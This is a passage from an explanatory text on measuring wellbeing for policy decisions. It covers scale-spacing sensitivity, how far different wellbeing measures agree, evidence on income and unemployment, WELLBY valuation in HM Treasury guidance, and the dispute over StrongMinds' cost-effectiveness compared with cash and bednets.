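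Changing the spacing between points on the scale could reverse about 60% of the estimates if any spacing is allowed, and about 25% if the spacing has to be plausible. Both figures overstate the problem because they use the worst spacing for each estimate, which will rarely match people's real spacing. Also, 81% of the estimates were for background variables that the original papers didn't print. Among the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions, plausible spacing reversed almost none that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

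Statistical significance is more fragile. Of the main results that were only just significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% could lose their significance under a plausible spacing of the scale points. But 95% of results with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the spacing. Estimates from natural experiments, such as policy reforms that affected only some people, were also harder to reverse than ordinary correlations.

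The problem also affects other survey measures. Kaiser and Lepinteur could reverse 41% of the wellbeing estimates in the five most prestigious economics journals if they allowed any spacing between the points on the scale. The share was 58% for ratings of trust and 56% for attitudes to risk, though economists use both measures with much less hesitation.

#### Why trade-offs are less safe than signs

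Uneven steps can change the size of an effect without changing its sign, because different events move people on different parts of the scale. Suppose that losing a job takes people from 5 to 3, and that a certain pay rise takes them from 7 to 8. With even steps, the job loss is twice as large as the pay rise. But if each step below 5 is worth 1.2 and each step above it 0.8, the job loss becomes 2.4 and the pay rise 0.8. Losing a job is still bad and a pay rise is still good, but it now takes three such pay rises instead of two to compensate for the job loss. This spacing departs from even steps by only about 0.07 on the cost measure, well below what people's answers suggest is normal.

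The same thing happens with real data. Across nine studies that included both unemployment and household income, the harm from unemployment was on average between 2 and 5 times the benefit of multiplying income by about 2.7 (one unit on a logarithmic scale), depending on which plausible spacing one chose. With any spacing allowed, the ratio ranged from 1 to 10.

Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend that researchers state how uneven the steps must be to reverse each important result, and give a range for every ratio. In their analysis of Gallup ladder scores from 1.2 million Americans, no spacing of the steps can reverse the finding that unemployment goes with lower scores and higher income with higher ones. If the steps are even, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need another $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. If unevenness of up to 0.2 on their measure is allowed, the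 figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. Estimates of cost-effectiveness rest on the same kind of ratio, so they need a range too.

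## Checking whether the result depends on the account chosen

Even a well-calibrated measure covers only one account of wellbeing, and a different account might have led to a different decision. Comparing the options on measures of more than one account can show whether it would. Suppose a council is choosing between a park and a bus route. If the park comes out ahead on residents' feelings, life evaluations and stated choices, the council can build it without settling what wellbeing is. It has to choose an account only if the rankings differ.

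### How closely the measures agree

This check would be unnecessary if every measure gave nearly the same results. Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, looked at how closely they agree in three online samples with 1,213 people in total, most of them in Britain or the United States. The questionnaires covered five kinds of wellbeing:

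- Feelings: how strongly people typically felt each of twelve emotions, such as pleased or worried.
- Life satisfaction: how far they agreed with six statements such as "I like how my life is going".
- Desire fulfilment: people listed the six things they most wanted in life and rated how far they had each one.
- Eudaimonia, which here means flourishing by an objective standard: for example, whether they had realised their creative or intellectual potential.
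- "Rich and Sexy" wellbeing: wealth, sex, beauty and social status.

| | Feelings | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfilment | Eudaimonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | | | |
| Desire fulfilment | 0.71 | 0.77 | | |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | |
| Rich and Sexy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

These correlations are corrected for random error, which makes two measures correlate less strongly than the things they measure. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two questionnaires each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.72, the corrected figure is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. Two questionnaires that measured the same thing would have a corrected correlation close to 1, and none of these pairs does.

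The true agreement may be weaker than the table suggests. A cheerful person may give high answers to everything, and saying how you "typically" feel requires a summary judgement, much like rating your life. In a German study by Knabe and colleagues, people rated their feelings during each part of a single day, and the correlation between those ratings and life satisfaction was only 0.32. That figure is probably too low, because one day is a noisy measure of how someone usually feels.

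Even a correlation of 0.8 would not guarantee that a policy moves both measures. Taller people are usually heavier, but a diet that makes people lighter doesn't make them shorter. Suppose mood M and life satisfaction S both depend on a person's temperament T, and each also depends on something of its own:

M = T + a

S = T + b

Suppose mood is M = T + a and life satisfaction is S = T + b. If T has a standard deviation of 2 points across people, a and b each have a standard deviation of 1, and the three are unrelated, then M and S correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Now suppose a training programme gives everyone a qualification they are proud of, which raises each person's b by 1 point. Life satisfaction rises by a point and mood stays the same. The correlation is still 0.8, so it doesn't show that the programme changed only one of the two.

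The measures also differ in what they correlate with. In Margolis and colleagues' data, the personality trait of open-mindedness correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia but at only 0.07 with life satisfaction. A school deciding whether to encourage open-mindedness for its pupils' sake could therefore reach different answers depending on which measure it used.

### Income

The best-known disagreement between two measures concerns money. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers to Gallup's daily survey of Americans from 2008 and 2009. People rated their lives on Cantril's ladder and answered yes or no when asked whether they had experienced particular feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday". Kahneman and Deaton averaged happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling into one score, and sadness and worry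 into another.

Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of income, which means that each doubling of income went with about the same rise. Feelings improved too, but only up to a point. The table shows how each income group differed from the one below it:

| | $90,000–120,000 compared with $60,000–90,000 | Over $120,000 compared with $90,000–120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, 0 to 10 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
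| Share reporting positive feelings | +0.8 points | +0.4 points |
| Share reporting sadness or worry | −1.3 points | +0.1 points |

Neither difference in feelings in the last column was statistically significant, although each group contained at least 40,000 people. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that feelings stop improving at about $75,000 a year. Newspapers and later researchers often repeated that figure, which is only the midpoint of the $60,000–90,000 group.

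If this was right, the choice of account made a large practical difference. A pay rise from $100,000 to $150,000 would improve a person's wellbeing on a life evaluation account but not on a hedonist one.

#### A finer measure of feelings

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) measured feelings by experience sampling. An app prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected 1,725,994 reports. Average feelings rose with the logarithm of income at almost the same rate up to $80,000 (a slope of 0.109) as above it (0.110).

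Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had hidden the gains at higher incomes, because someone who had a pleasant day and someone who had a wonderful one would both answer yes to "happiness". In the studies that found a plateau, over 70% of the poorest people's answers about positive feelings were at the maximum, as were well over 80% of better-off people's. On the continuous scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the maximum.

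The app's users had chosen to take part, so they weren't a representative sample. Killingsworth argues that their life satisfaction rose with income just as it does in representative surveys, and that an unrepresentative sample would be unlikely to produce such a straight line by accident. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover people without jobs, whom the study left out.

#### The joint reanalysis

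Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the problem together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and published the results in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They accepted that the app's scale was the more sensitive one and looked in its data for a group whose feelings levelled off.

They ranked the people in each income band by happiness and compared those at the same rank across bands, instead of averaging everyone in a band. They split the data at $100,000, roughly where Kahneman and Deaton's plateau would have begun after inflation. At the 15th percentile, where 85% of people in the band are happier, the slope of happiness against income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed (1.33 below and 1.21 above),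 and at the 85th it was steeper above $100,000 than below.

The three researchers concluded that both original studies were partly right. The yes-or-no questions had in effect measured unhappiness, because they separated people who had a bad day from everyone else but could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy. The researchers compare them to a memory test that nearly every healthy person passes, which can detect dementia but can't rank healthy people. Kahneman and Deaton had found a plateau among the unhappy and attributed it to everybody. Killingsworth had averaged across everyone, so the flattening among the least happy and the steepening among the happiest roughly cancelled out.

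The plateau among the unhappy is the least secure part of this account. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, and among the unhappiest 15% it did. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a line with a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight one. Any flattening seemed to begin only above $200,000, where there were few people.

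#### What remains of the disagreement

Income has a weaker relationship with feelings than with life evaluations. In Killingsworth's data, its correlation was 0.09 with feelings and 0.17 with life evaluations. Median happiness was about 5 points out of 100 higher for people on $250,000 than for people on $15,000. That income gap is about four doublings, so each doubling goes with little more than 1 point. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, having a headache had over four times as large an association with positive feelings as a fourfold difference in income. Headaches had a smaller association than income with the life-evaluation ladder.

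Not all other studies agree with Killingsworth. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* (2022) lists analyses of American and German diaries that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. The American diaries used a scale from 0 to 6, so yes-or-no questions can't fully explain the missing relationship, though a few ratings from one day could easily obscure one this weak. By contrast, *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) found that people in 33 European countries reported better feelings and higher life satisfaction where national income was higher, and when it rose within a country. The study used several graded questions about feelings, and suggests that cruder measures may explain some of the earlier weak results.

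Whether any of this affects a decision depends on the decision. Consider a tax that moves $1,000 from a household on $200,000 to one on $20,000. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the poorer household gains nearly ten times as much as the richer one loses:

ln(21,000/20,000) ÷ ln(200,000/199,000) ≈ 9.7

The ratio is the same for feelings and for life evaluations because the slope cancels out. A plateau in feelings would strengthen the case for the transfer, since the richer household would feel no worse after losing the money. Both measures therefore support the transfer, even though the effect of income differs between them. The choice of measure could still matter when deciding whether to spend the $1,000 on raising incomes or on treating chronic headaches.

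Both conclusions assume that income causes the differences, but these studies can't establish that because they compare richer and poorer people at one time. Kahneman and Deaton say their data don't show how someone would feel after a pay rise.

### Unemployment

Improving the measure of feelings removed much of the conflict over income, but a study that measured feelings in detail found a conflict over unemployment. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. They used the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one.

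| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Affect balance (pleasant minus unpleasant feelings) | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Time in which the strongest feeling was unpleasant | 15% | 17% |
| Satisfaction with each activity, weighted by time, 0 to 10 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

Only the difference in life satisfaction was statistically significant. The two groups differed in other ways. For example, 55% of the workers had a degree, compared with 14% of the unemployed. After the researchers adjusted for education, income, health and similar factors, the gap in life satisfaction shrank from 2.5 points to about 1.2. Because of the adjustment for income, the smaller figure leaves out the harm unemployment does by reducing income.

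#### The role of time use

Unemployed people felt worse than workers during almost every activity the two groups shared. Their affect balance was 5.0 while eating, compared with 6.2 for workers, and 4.4 while watching television, compared with 5.3. But workers spent nearly six hours of the average day working, when their affect balance was only 2.7. The unemployed could use that time for other things, and they spent almost twice as long socialising as workers did.

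Knabe and colleagues separated the two effects. Let h be the share of waking time that a group spends on an activity and A its affect balance during that activity, with E for employed and U for unemployed. The difference between the groups' days is then

Σ h_E(A_U − A_E) + Σ (h_U − h_E)A_U

The first sum, the "saddening effect", is how much worse the workers would feel if they kept their timetable but enjoyed each activity only as much as the unemployed do. It came to −0.45. The unemployed had no ratings for work, so the researchers used the workers' own ratings for it. The second sum, the effect of spending time differently, came to +0.46, which almost exactly cancelled the first.

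If this explanation is right, the unemployed should fare worse relative to workers on days when nobody has to work. Their affect balance was slightly better than workers' on weekdays (4.14 against 4.00) but worse on Sundays (4.68 against 5.58). However, the Sunday figures come from only 120 people, and the Sunday difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other characteristics.

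#### Later studies

The finding on life satisfaction has held up much better than the finding on feelings. *The Measure Matters* (Dolan, Kudrna and Stone, 2016) used time diaries from 21,736 Americans and again found that the unemployed rated their lives lower but had similar daily feelings. *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment* (Krueger and Mueller, 2012) found that unemployed Americans were sadder over an average day, and that their sadness fell when they found work. The fall in sadness is especially informative because it compares the same people before and after they found work.

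In *Replication*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) reexamined both American results and found that they depended on who counted as employed or unemployed and on which feelings the researchers used. The unemployed were sadder and in more pain, but this difference can disappear when researchers average those feelings with tiredness and stress. Krueger and Mueller had looked only at weekdays and at people who had recently lost their jobs.

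*Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2020) found that unemployed people in Britain enjoyed their days more, on average, than workers did. The survey it used was nationally representative and had people rate every activity in two days, but it included only 123 unemployed people. The paper also cites a German study that followed people over time and found that losing a job lowered their life satisfaction but made their feelings worse only in the short run. The short-lived effect on feelings would help explain why studies of the recently unemployed and the long-term unemployed disagree.

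#### What a government should do

A government that went by life evaluations would make getting people back to work a high priority. Higher benefits would help, but unemployment lowers life satisfaction by much more than the fall in income can explain. The estimated monetary value of that loss also depends on what period people are rating. Benjamin and colleagues show that an estimate of, say, £50,000 is a single payment if people are rating their wellbeing at the moment. If they are rating their whole lifetime, then under some simplifying assumptions it is a payment for every year, and the total is many times higher.

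A government that counted only feelings would have less reason to pay for job placements. On Knabe and colleagues' figures, moving someone from the average unemployed day to the average working day wouldn't make them feel any better. The government might do more good by spending the money on making work and commuting less unpleasant, or on relieving the sadness that unemployed people feel at meals and in the evenings. Requiring more job applications would make unemployed people's days worse unless it led to work they liked, since job seeking had the lowest affect balance of anything they did. The government would still have to consider other people's feelings, including those of the unemployed person's family and of everyone who relies on services funded by taxes on wages.

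On a preference account, the government should find out what unemployed people want. About a quarter of those in the German study had looked for work the day before, for over two hours on average. Some may have looked only to keep their benefits, so a better test would be to offer people a choice between a particular job and a higher benefit. Many might choose the job without expecting to feel happier in it, as people did in the studies that compared choices with expected happiness.

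The accounts therefore agree on helping people into jobs they want and enjoy, but disagree about a dull full-time job that makes someone prouder of their life without making their days feel better. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Hoang and Knabe warn against concluding from their results that governments needn't worry about unemployment. Anyone who counts only feelings would need another reason to accept that warning, such as the distress of the early months or the effects on other people.

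Some of the gap could still come from how the researchers measured it. Interviewers recruited the unemployed at employment offices, which may have drawn their attention to being out of work. Unemployed people might also have come to rate a mediocre afternoon as a 7. But large surveys that recruit people in other ways find the same drop in life satisfaction, and all three of the German study's measures of the day gave similar results. Most of the gap probably reflects a real difference between how people feel during the day and how they evaluate their lives. People can get used to life without a job and still think a good life includes one.

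### A procedure for other cases

The two cases suggest a procedure for anyone evaluating a policy:

1. Measure at least two targets in the same people. Use scales of similar length and detail, since comparing an eleven-step ladder with yes-or-no questions is what caused the trouble over income.
2. Before seeing any results, state which measure will decide and why. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever one makes the policy look good.
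3. Report every measure, and point out where they diverge. A significant effect on one and an insignificant effect on another isn't enough to establish a divergence, because the second estimate may simply be less precise. Compare the two effects directly.
4. Ask whether the gap comes from the target or the instrument. Check how many answers are at the top of each scale, how reliable each measure is, what period it covers and which questions came before it. If a better instrument closes the gap, the accounts never disagreed. If the gap remains, the decision depends on the account.

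Suppose a city randomly offers jobs to half of 2,000 long-term unemployed people. It announces that life satisfaction will decide whether the scheme continues, because the scheme aims to give people a life they think well of. It also says it will redesign the jobs if affect balance falls by more than 0.3 points. After a year, life satisfaction is 0.8 points higher among those offered jobs, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.1. Affect balance is 0.1 points lower, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.3.

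The scheme has passed the test the city set, but the city can't yet rule out harm to people's feelings, since a fall of 0.5 is still possible. If each person described only one day, the city could ask about several more days before deciding whether to redesign the jobs. Suppose the interval then narrows to between −0.2 and 0. The city can now rule out the fall it was worried about, and it has good evidence that the jobs improved how people judge their lives without making their days any more pleasant. Whether that is worth the money depends on which of the two the city wants to improve, and it can't settle that by collecting more data about the same people.

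## Turning scores into a comparison of options

The city that offered jobs to the unemployed has good evidence that the offer raised life satisfaction by about 0.8 points, but it still can't tell whether spending the money on debt advice or better buses would have done more good. To compare programmes of different sizes and lengths, it needs a common unit. The usual one is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year.

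### Counting WELLBYs

In the simplest case, the formula is

WELLBYs = change in score × number of people × number of years

A programme that raises satisfaction by 0.5 points for 100 people over 2 years yields 0.5 × 100 × 2 = 100 WELLBYs. When the effect differs between people or fades over time, the researcher adds up each person's gain in each year:

W = Σ_i Σ_t δ^t (S_it − S⁰_it)

Here S_it is person i's score in year t with the programme, and S⁰_it is what the score would have been without the programme. The discount factor δ sets how much a later year counts. If δ is 1, all years count equally, and if it is 0.985, each year counts 1.5% less than the one before.

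For the city, a gain of 0.8 points for each of 1,000 people comes to 800 WELLBYs if it lasts a year. If the scheme cost £4 million, each WELLBY cost £5,000. A city with a fixed budget and no other aims would fund the options with the lowest cost per WELLBY until the money ran out.

This rule makes several assumptions:

- Life satisfaction is close enough to wellbeing for the decision at hand.
- The steps on the scale are equal, and a one-point change means the same amount for everyone.
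- Size and duration trade off exactly, so half a point for four years is as good as two points for one year.
- A point is worth the same whoever gets it. Raising someone from 2 to 3 counts no more than raising someone else from 8 to 9, although many people would help the first person before the second.
- The programme caused the change, and the change lasts as long as the researcher supposes.

The last assumption often does the most damage in practice, because few studies follow people for long.

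### The health-based alternative

Health economists have long used a similar unit, the quality-adjusted life year or QALY. It gives a year in full health a weight of 1 and a year in a state as bad as death a weight of 0. People's preferences determine the weights for states in between. If people consider 7 years in full health as good as 10 years with a certain illness, a year with that illness counts as 0.7. The most common questionnaire for describing these states covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

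The QALY depends on people judging health states they may never have experienced, and people often predict their feelings badly. The WELLBY uses ratings from people living with the condition, though their standards may have changed since they fell ill. The WELLBY also covers more than health. For example, a lonely person who makes friends may gain a lot of life satisfaction but hardly any QALYs.

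### A price in pounds

A cost per WELLBY ranks the options, but it doesn't show whether the best of them is worth paying for, which requires a monetary value for a WELLBY. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, a 2021 supplement to the Green Book (the British government's manual for assessing spending proposals), values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000 each, the city's 800 WELLBYs are worth £10.4 million.

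The two ends of the range come from separate calculations, and £13,000 is the midpoint. The lower end starts from the official value of a QALY, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and officials assumed that a state as bad as death corresponds to a score of 1. One QALY then equals 7 points of life satisfaction for a year:

£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

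The upper end starts from income. If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, an extra pound raises it by β/M, where M is the person's income and β measures how strongly satisfaction responds. One point for one year is then worth M/β. HM Treasury took β from a 2021 study by Fujiwara, who estimated it at 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Such a scale has seven possible answers and a 0 to 10 scale has eleven, so officials multiplied by 11/7 to get 1.96. With average earnings of £30,673, the result is

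£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

Neither calculation is very secure. If a state as bad as death corresponds to a score of 2 instead of 1, the lower end rises to about £11,700. If income has half the estimated effect, the upper end doubles. The upper end also depends on how one chooses to convert between the scales. It becomes about £14,700 if one compares the distance between the ends of the two scales (10 points and 6) instead of the number of answers.

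The two calculations also mix different accounts of wellbeing. The QALY's money value comes from what people say they would pay to reduce risks to their lives, so the lower end uses stated preferences to put a money value on life satisfaction.

Officials use the same price for a point of satisfaction for everyone. If they used each person's own income in the second formula, a point would be worth twice as much for someone earning £60,000 as for someone earning £30,000. HM Treasury rejects this on equity grounds, as it does when valuing life and health.

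A flat price works less well for large changes. Under the same income formula, someone earning £30,673 a year would give up about £12,300 of annual income to gain one point, but would need about £20,400 more to make up for losing one. Officials can use this formula as a sensitivity test when the change exceeds about 0.5 points.

HM Treasury discounts future WELLBYs at 1.5% a year for the first 30 years and at a lower rate after that. In one of its examples, a trial finds a gain of 0.2 points over two years, worth £2,600 per person per year before discounting. In another, moving from moderate to mild loneliness is associated with a gain of 0.7 points, or £9,100 a year, though it is unclear how much of that gain is caused by the reduced loneliness.

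The guidance also compares the method with stated preferences in a study of flooding for the company Anglian Water:

| Incident | Value per property from life satisfaction | Value from stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Water flooding inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewer flooding inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewer flooding outside | £16,375 | £7,200 |

The first column reflects floods that customers had experienced, while the second comes from asking people about reducing the risk of a hypothetical flood. People may underestimate how bad a flood is until they have been through one. Flooded households may also have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

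Officials are not supposed to use life satisfaction to value every benefit. The effect of a trip to the cinema or a slightly safer road junction is too small to show up in anyone's score. HM Treasury recommends QALYs where there is direct evidence of an effect on health, and adding a life satisfaction value to them would risk counting the same benefit twice.

The current edition of the manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, has been in force since February 2026. It keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the supplementary guidance for its value, so the 2021 price still applies, adjusted for inflation and economic growth. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, she pointed to the February edition and gave no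 date for an update.

### When an option makes lives longer

The options so far have changed how well people live, but not how long. Suppose the alternative to the 100-WELLBY programme is an operation that gives one person 40 more years at a score of 6. The researcher must compare those years with not being alive, which nobody can rate on a survey. The researcher therefore needs a neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Each extra year counts only for the difference between its score and the neutral point.

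| Neutral point | WELLBYs from the operation | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 × (6 − 0) = 240 | Operation |
| 2 | 40 × (6 − 2) = 160 | Operation |
| 5 | 40 × (6 − 5) = 40 | Programme |

The two options tie when the neutral point is 3.5. Discounting at 1.5% a year lowers that point to about 2.7, because most of the operation's benefit is decades away. The programme's figure doesn't depend on the neutral point, since its participants would be alive with or without it.

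Putting the neutral point at 0, the bottom of the scale, as some economists have done, means that nobody can report a life that is bad for them overall, however much they are suffering. Putting it at 5, the middle of the scale, implies that a large part of the world's population would be no worse off if they didn't exist.

Researchers have therefore asked people, though so far only in very small surveys. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, surveyed 128 people in Britain. On average, they were indifferent between being alive and being dead at a score of 1.3, but they placed "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3. So people apparently think a life can be worth living even if the person is dissatisfied with it.

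The group also lists three earlier surveys. In Britain, 75 people preferred not existing to a life below about 2. A 2019 survey of 70 people by the research organisation IDinsight put that threshold at 0.56. In a pilot by the think tank Rethink Priorities, 35 people gave an average of 24.9 on a scale from 0 (the worst suffering) to 100 (the greatest happiness), which did not measure life satisfaction.

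All of these answers favour the operation in the example if years count equally. They are weak evidence about the neutral point, because someone asked whether they would rather be dead may think of their children, their religion or their fear of dying. Those can be reasons to stay alive even when life isn't good for the person living it. HM Treasury chose a score of 1 as the neutral point. It thought 2 was probably too high, partly because more people give scores of 2 or lower than take their own lives. That comparison has the same weakness, since people in despair often go on living for the sake of others.

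### Therapy, cash and bednets

These choices have mattered in a long dispute about StrongMinds, a charity that provides group therapy for depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. The therapy focuses on relationships and social support. Community members with a few weeks' training lead weekly 90-minute sessions, and the course now lasts six weeks.

The Happier Lives Institute estimated in 2022 that StrongMinds produced 77 WELLBYs for every $1,000, compared with 8 for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, reviewed the estimate in March 2023 and arrived at 17. The two calculations went as follows:

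| Step | 2022 estimate | GiveWell's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect on depression, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Allowance for wishing to please the interviewer | None | × 0.8 |
| Further allowance for publication bias | None | × 0.85 |
| Allowance for weaker results outside trials | None | × 0.75 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Multiplier for the rest of the household | 3.6 | 1.6 |
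| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per person treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

They agreed on the initial effect, but their estimates of the benefit per person treated differed by a factor of seven. GiveWell calls several of its adjustments subjective guesses and gives a range of 3 to 57 WELLBYs per $1,000.

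#### From depression to life satisfaction

Trials of therapy usually measure symptoms of depression and rarely ask about life satisfaction. The 2022 estimate was based on the assumption that an improvement of one standard deviation in depression goes with an improvement of one standard deviation in life satisfaction. It used a standard deviation of 2.17 points for life satisfaction, taken from surveys of general populations.

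GiveWell first multiplied this figure by 0.9, because the effect on subjective wellbeing was 0.89 times the effect on depression in five therapy studies that measured both. It then multiplied by 0.8, because life satisfaction probably varies less among people with depression than in the general population, so each standard deviation is worth fewer points. The result is 2.17 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.56.

The tops of the two scales also differ, because the best score on a depression questionnaire means having no symptoms, which falls well short of being completely satisfied with life. But going from severe to moderate depression might raise life satisfaction by more than the formula implies. Happier Lives Institute (2025) still uses the one-to-one conversion but now adjusts for the narrower range of scores among people with depression. Asking trial participants the life satisfaction question would largely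 remove the need to convert.

#### How long the benefit lasts

An effect that starts at one point of life satisfaction and falls steadily to zero over four years yields 2 WELLBYs. If it falls steadily to zero over two years, it yields 1. The duration of an effect therefore matters as much as its initial size, and researchers know much less about duration.

In the 2022 estimate, the benefits lasted up to five years, based on studies that followed people after various kinds of therapy. GiveWell knew of no study in a low-income country that had followed people for more than 15 months after this group therapy, and doubted that four to eight weeks of sessions would help for that long, so it cut the duration multiplier by a fifth. But it accepted that therapy from non-specialists can have lasting effects, since two recent trials of other programmes had found them.

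#### Pleasing the interviewer

People who have spent weeks in a free therapy group may tell an interviewer that they feel better because they think the interviewer hopes to hear it. Researchers have tested for this by telling some participants which answer they expect, and this usually changes the answers little. GiveWell was not reassured, because someone who has been through the therapy already believes that it is supposed to help, and a remark from an interviewer is unlikely to change that belief. Participants might also adjust their answers to get more treatment for themselves or others.

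The Happier Lives Institute replies that the available evidence, though limited, suggests no major problem, and that the concern probably applies to all self-reported outcomes. The second point is a better defence of the comparison with cash than of the comparison with bednets. People who receive $1,000 may also want to seem grateful, so the bias could partly cancel out. But most of the benefit of bednets comes from preventing deaths, which researchers can count without asking anyone how they feel.

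#### The rest of the household

The largest single disagreement was about how much the therapy helped people who lived with participants but never attended a session. The 2022 estimate assumed that each participant lived with about five other people, and that each of them got 53% of the participant's benefit. Almost three quarters of the estimated total benefit therefore went to these household members.

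The 53% came from three studies involving children with serious problems. Two treated the caregivers of children who had a neurological or psychiatric illness, and the third treated children after car accidents. A sick child probably depends on its mother's state of mind more than most relatives do, so GiveWell expected smaller effects in ordinary households and guessed 15%. A blog post had also pointed out that the parents' depression got worse in the car accident study, but the estimate counted this as an improvement. Correcting the error lowered the figure to 38%. The Happier Lives Institute now uses 16%, close to GiveWell's guess.

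#### How the estimates moved

*The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024) describes changes in the Happier Lives Institute's analysis. The estimate for StrongMinds fell to 30 WELLBYs per $1,000 after a systematic review in 2023, then rose to 40 in November 2024, partly because treatment had become cheaper. The current analysis combines 84 trials of psychotherapy in poorer countries, one trial related to StrongMinds and the charity's own monitoring data. The institute rates the quality of this evidence as low to moderate.

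It now puts the benefit at 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated, including the household. GiveWell's 2023 guess was also 1.8. The two may still disagree about the parts, and the programme has changed since 2023, but GiveWell's sceptical estimate of the total has held up well. The difference between 40 and 17 comes almost entirely from the cost, which is now $45 per person instead of $105.

StrongMinds has halved its course from 12 weeks to 6, and partner organisations now deliver 78% of the therapy, often through government health workers and teachers. The lower cost of $45 covers only StrongMinds' own spending. That is the right figure for a donor who wants to know what a gift to StrongMinds achieves, provided the partners would not otherwise have used the time for something equally valuable. A government deciding whether to run the programme itself would also have to count the workers' time.

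#### A disappointing trial

In 2023 GiveWell was waiting for the results of a large trial in Uganda by Sarah Baird, Berk Özler and colleagues. They came out in 2024 and showed only a small effect. McGuire and colleagues calculate that, based on this trial alone, StrongMinds would produce 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than the 7.55 they now estimate for cash.

They gave the trial 20% of the weight. It tested a 2019 pilot in which StrongMinds worked through a partner for the first time, with adolescents as patients and inexperienced young people leading the groups. About 44% of participants never attended a session, and the later interviews took place during the Covid pandemic.

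Most of these are good reasons to expect better results from the current programme, which mainly serves adults. The trial's use of a partner is a weaker reason, because partners now deliver most of the therapy. A first attempt may go worse than later ones, but the trial is still some of the best evidence on what can go wrong when partners deliver StrongMinds' programme.

The weight given to the trial affects the size of the estimate more than the ranking against cash. If the final figure is roughly a weighted average, the other evidence must imply about 49 WELLBYs per $1,000. Giving the trial half the weight would lower the estimate to about 28, still well over three times the figure for cash. The estimate would fall to the level of cash only if the trial had nearly all the weight. This comparison assumes that the other evidence is sound, and much of it is open to the same doubts about self-reports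 and duration. StrongMinds is raising money for a further trial.

#### Against cash

Happier Lives Institute's *How we vet charities* estimates that StrongMinds is 5.3 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. A $1,000 transfer yields 9.2 WELLBYs and costs $1,221 in total to deliver, so cash transfers yield 7.55 WELLBYs per $1,000 spent.

The two figures are for different groups of people. StrongMinds treats people with depression, while GiveDirectly helps poor people whether or not they are depressed. So the comparison suggests that a donor can do more good by treating depression, but it doesn't imply that poor people in general would be better off with therapy than with money.

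GiveWell also tested the 2022 estimate against common sense. The estimate implied that a place in a therapy group was worth more to the person receiving it than a $1,000 transfer, and few people would expect recipients to agree. GiveWell concedes that people may not know what would make them best off, so this objection is more a reason for caution than a refutation. The estimate has since fallen to 1.80 WELLBYs for a whole household, well below the 9.2 from the transfer, but therapy now ranks higher per dollar because it costs much less.

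#### Against bednets

The Against Malaria Foundation provides insecticide-treated bednets, which mainly save lives, so the comparison depends on the neutral point. The Happier Lives Institute's 2022 method, as GiveWell describes it, assumed that preventing a death cost $3,000 and gave someone 50 more years at an average satisfaction of 4.95. With a neutral point of n, those extra years are worth 50 × (4.95 − n) WELLBYs per $3,000. Less grief and higher incomes add about 6 WELLBYs per $1,000.

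| Neutral point | Bednets, WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 81 |
| 2 | 56 |
| 2.5 | 47 |
| 5 | 6 |

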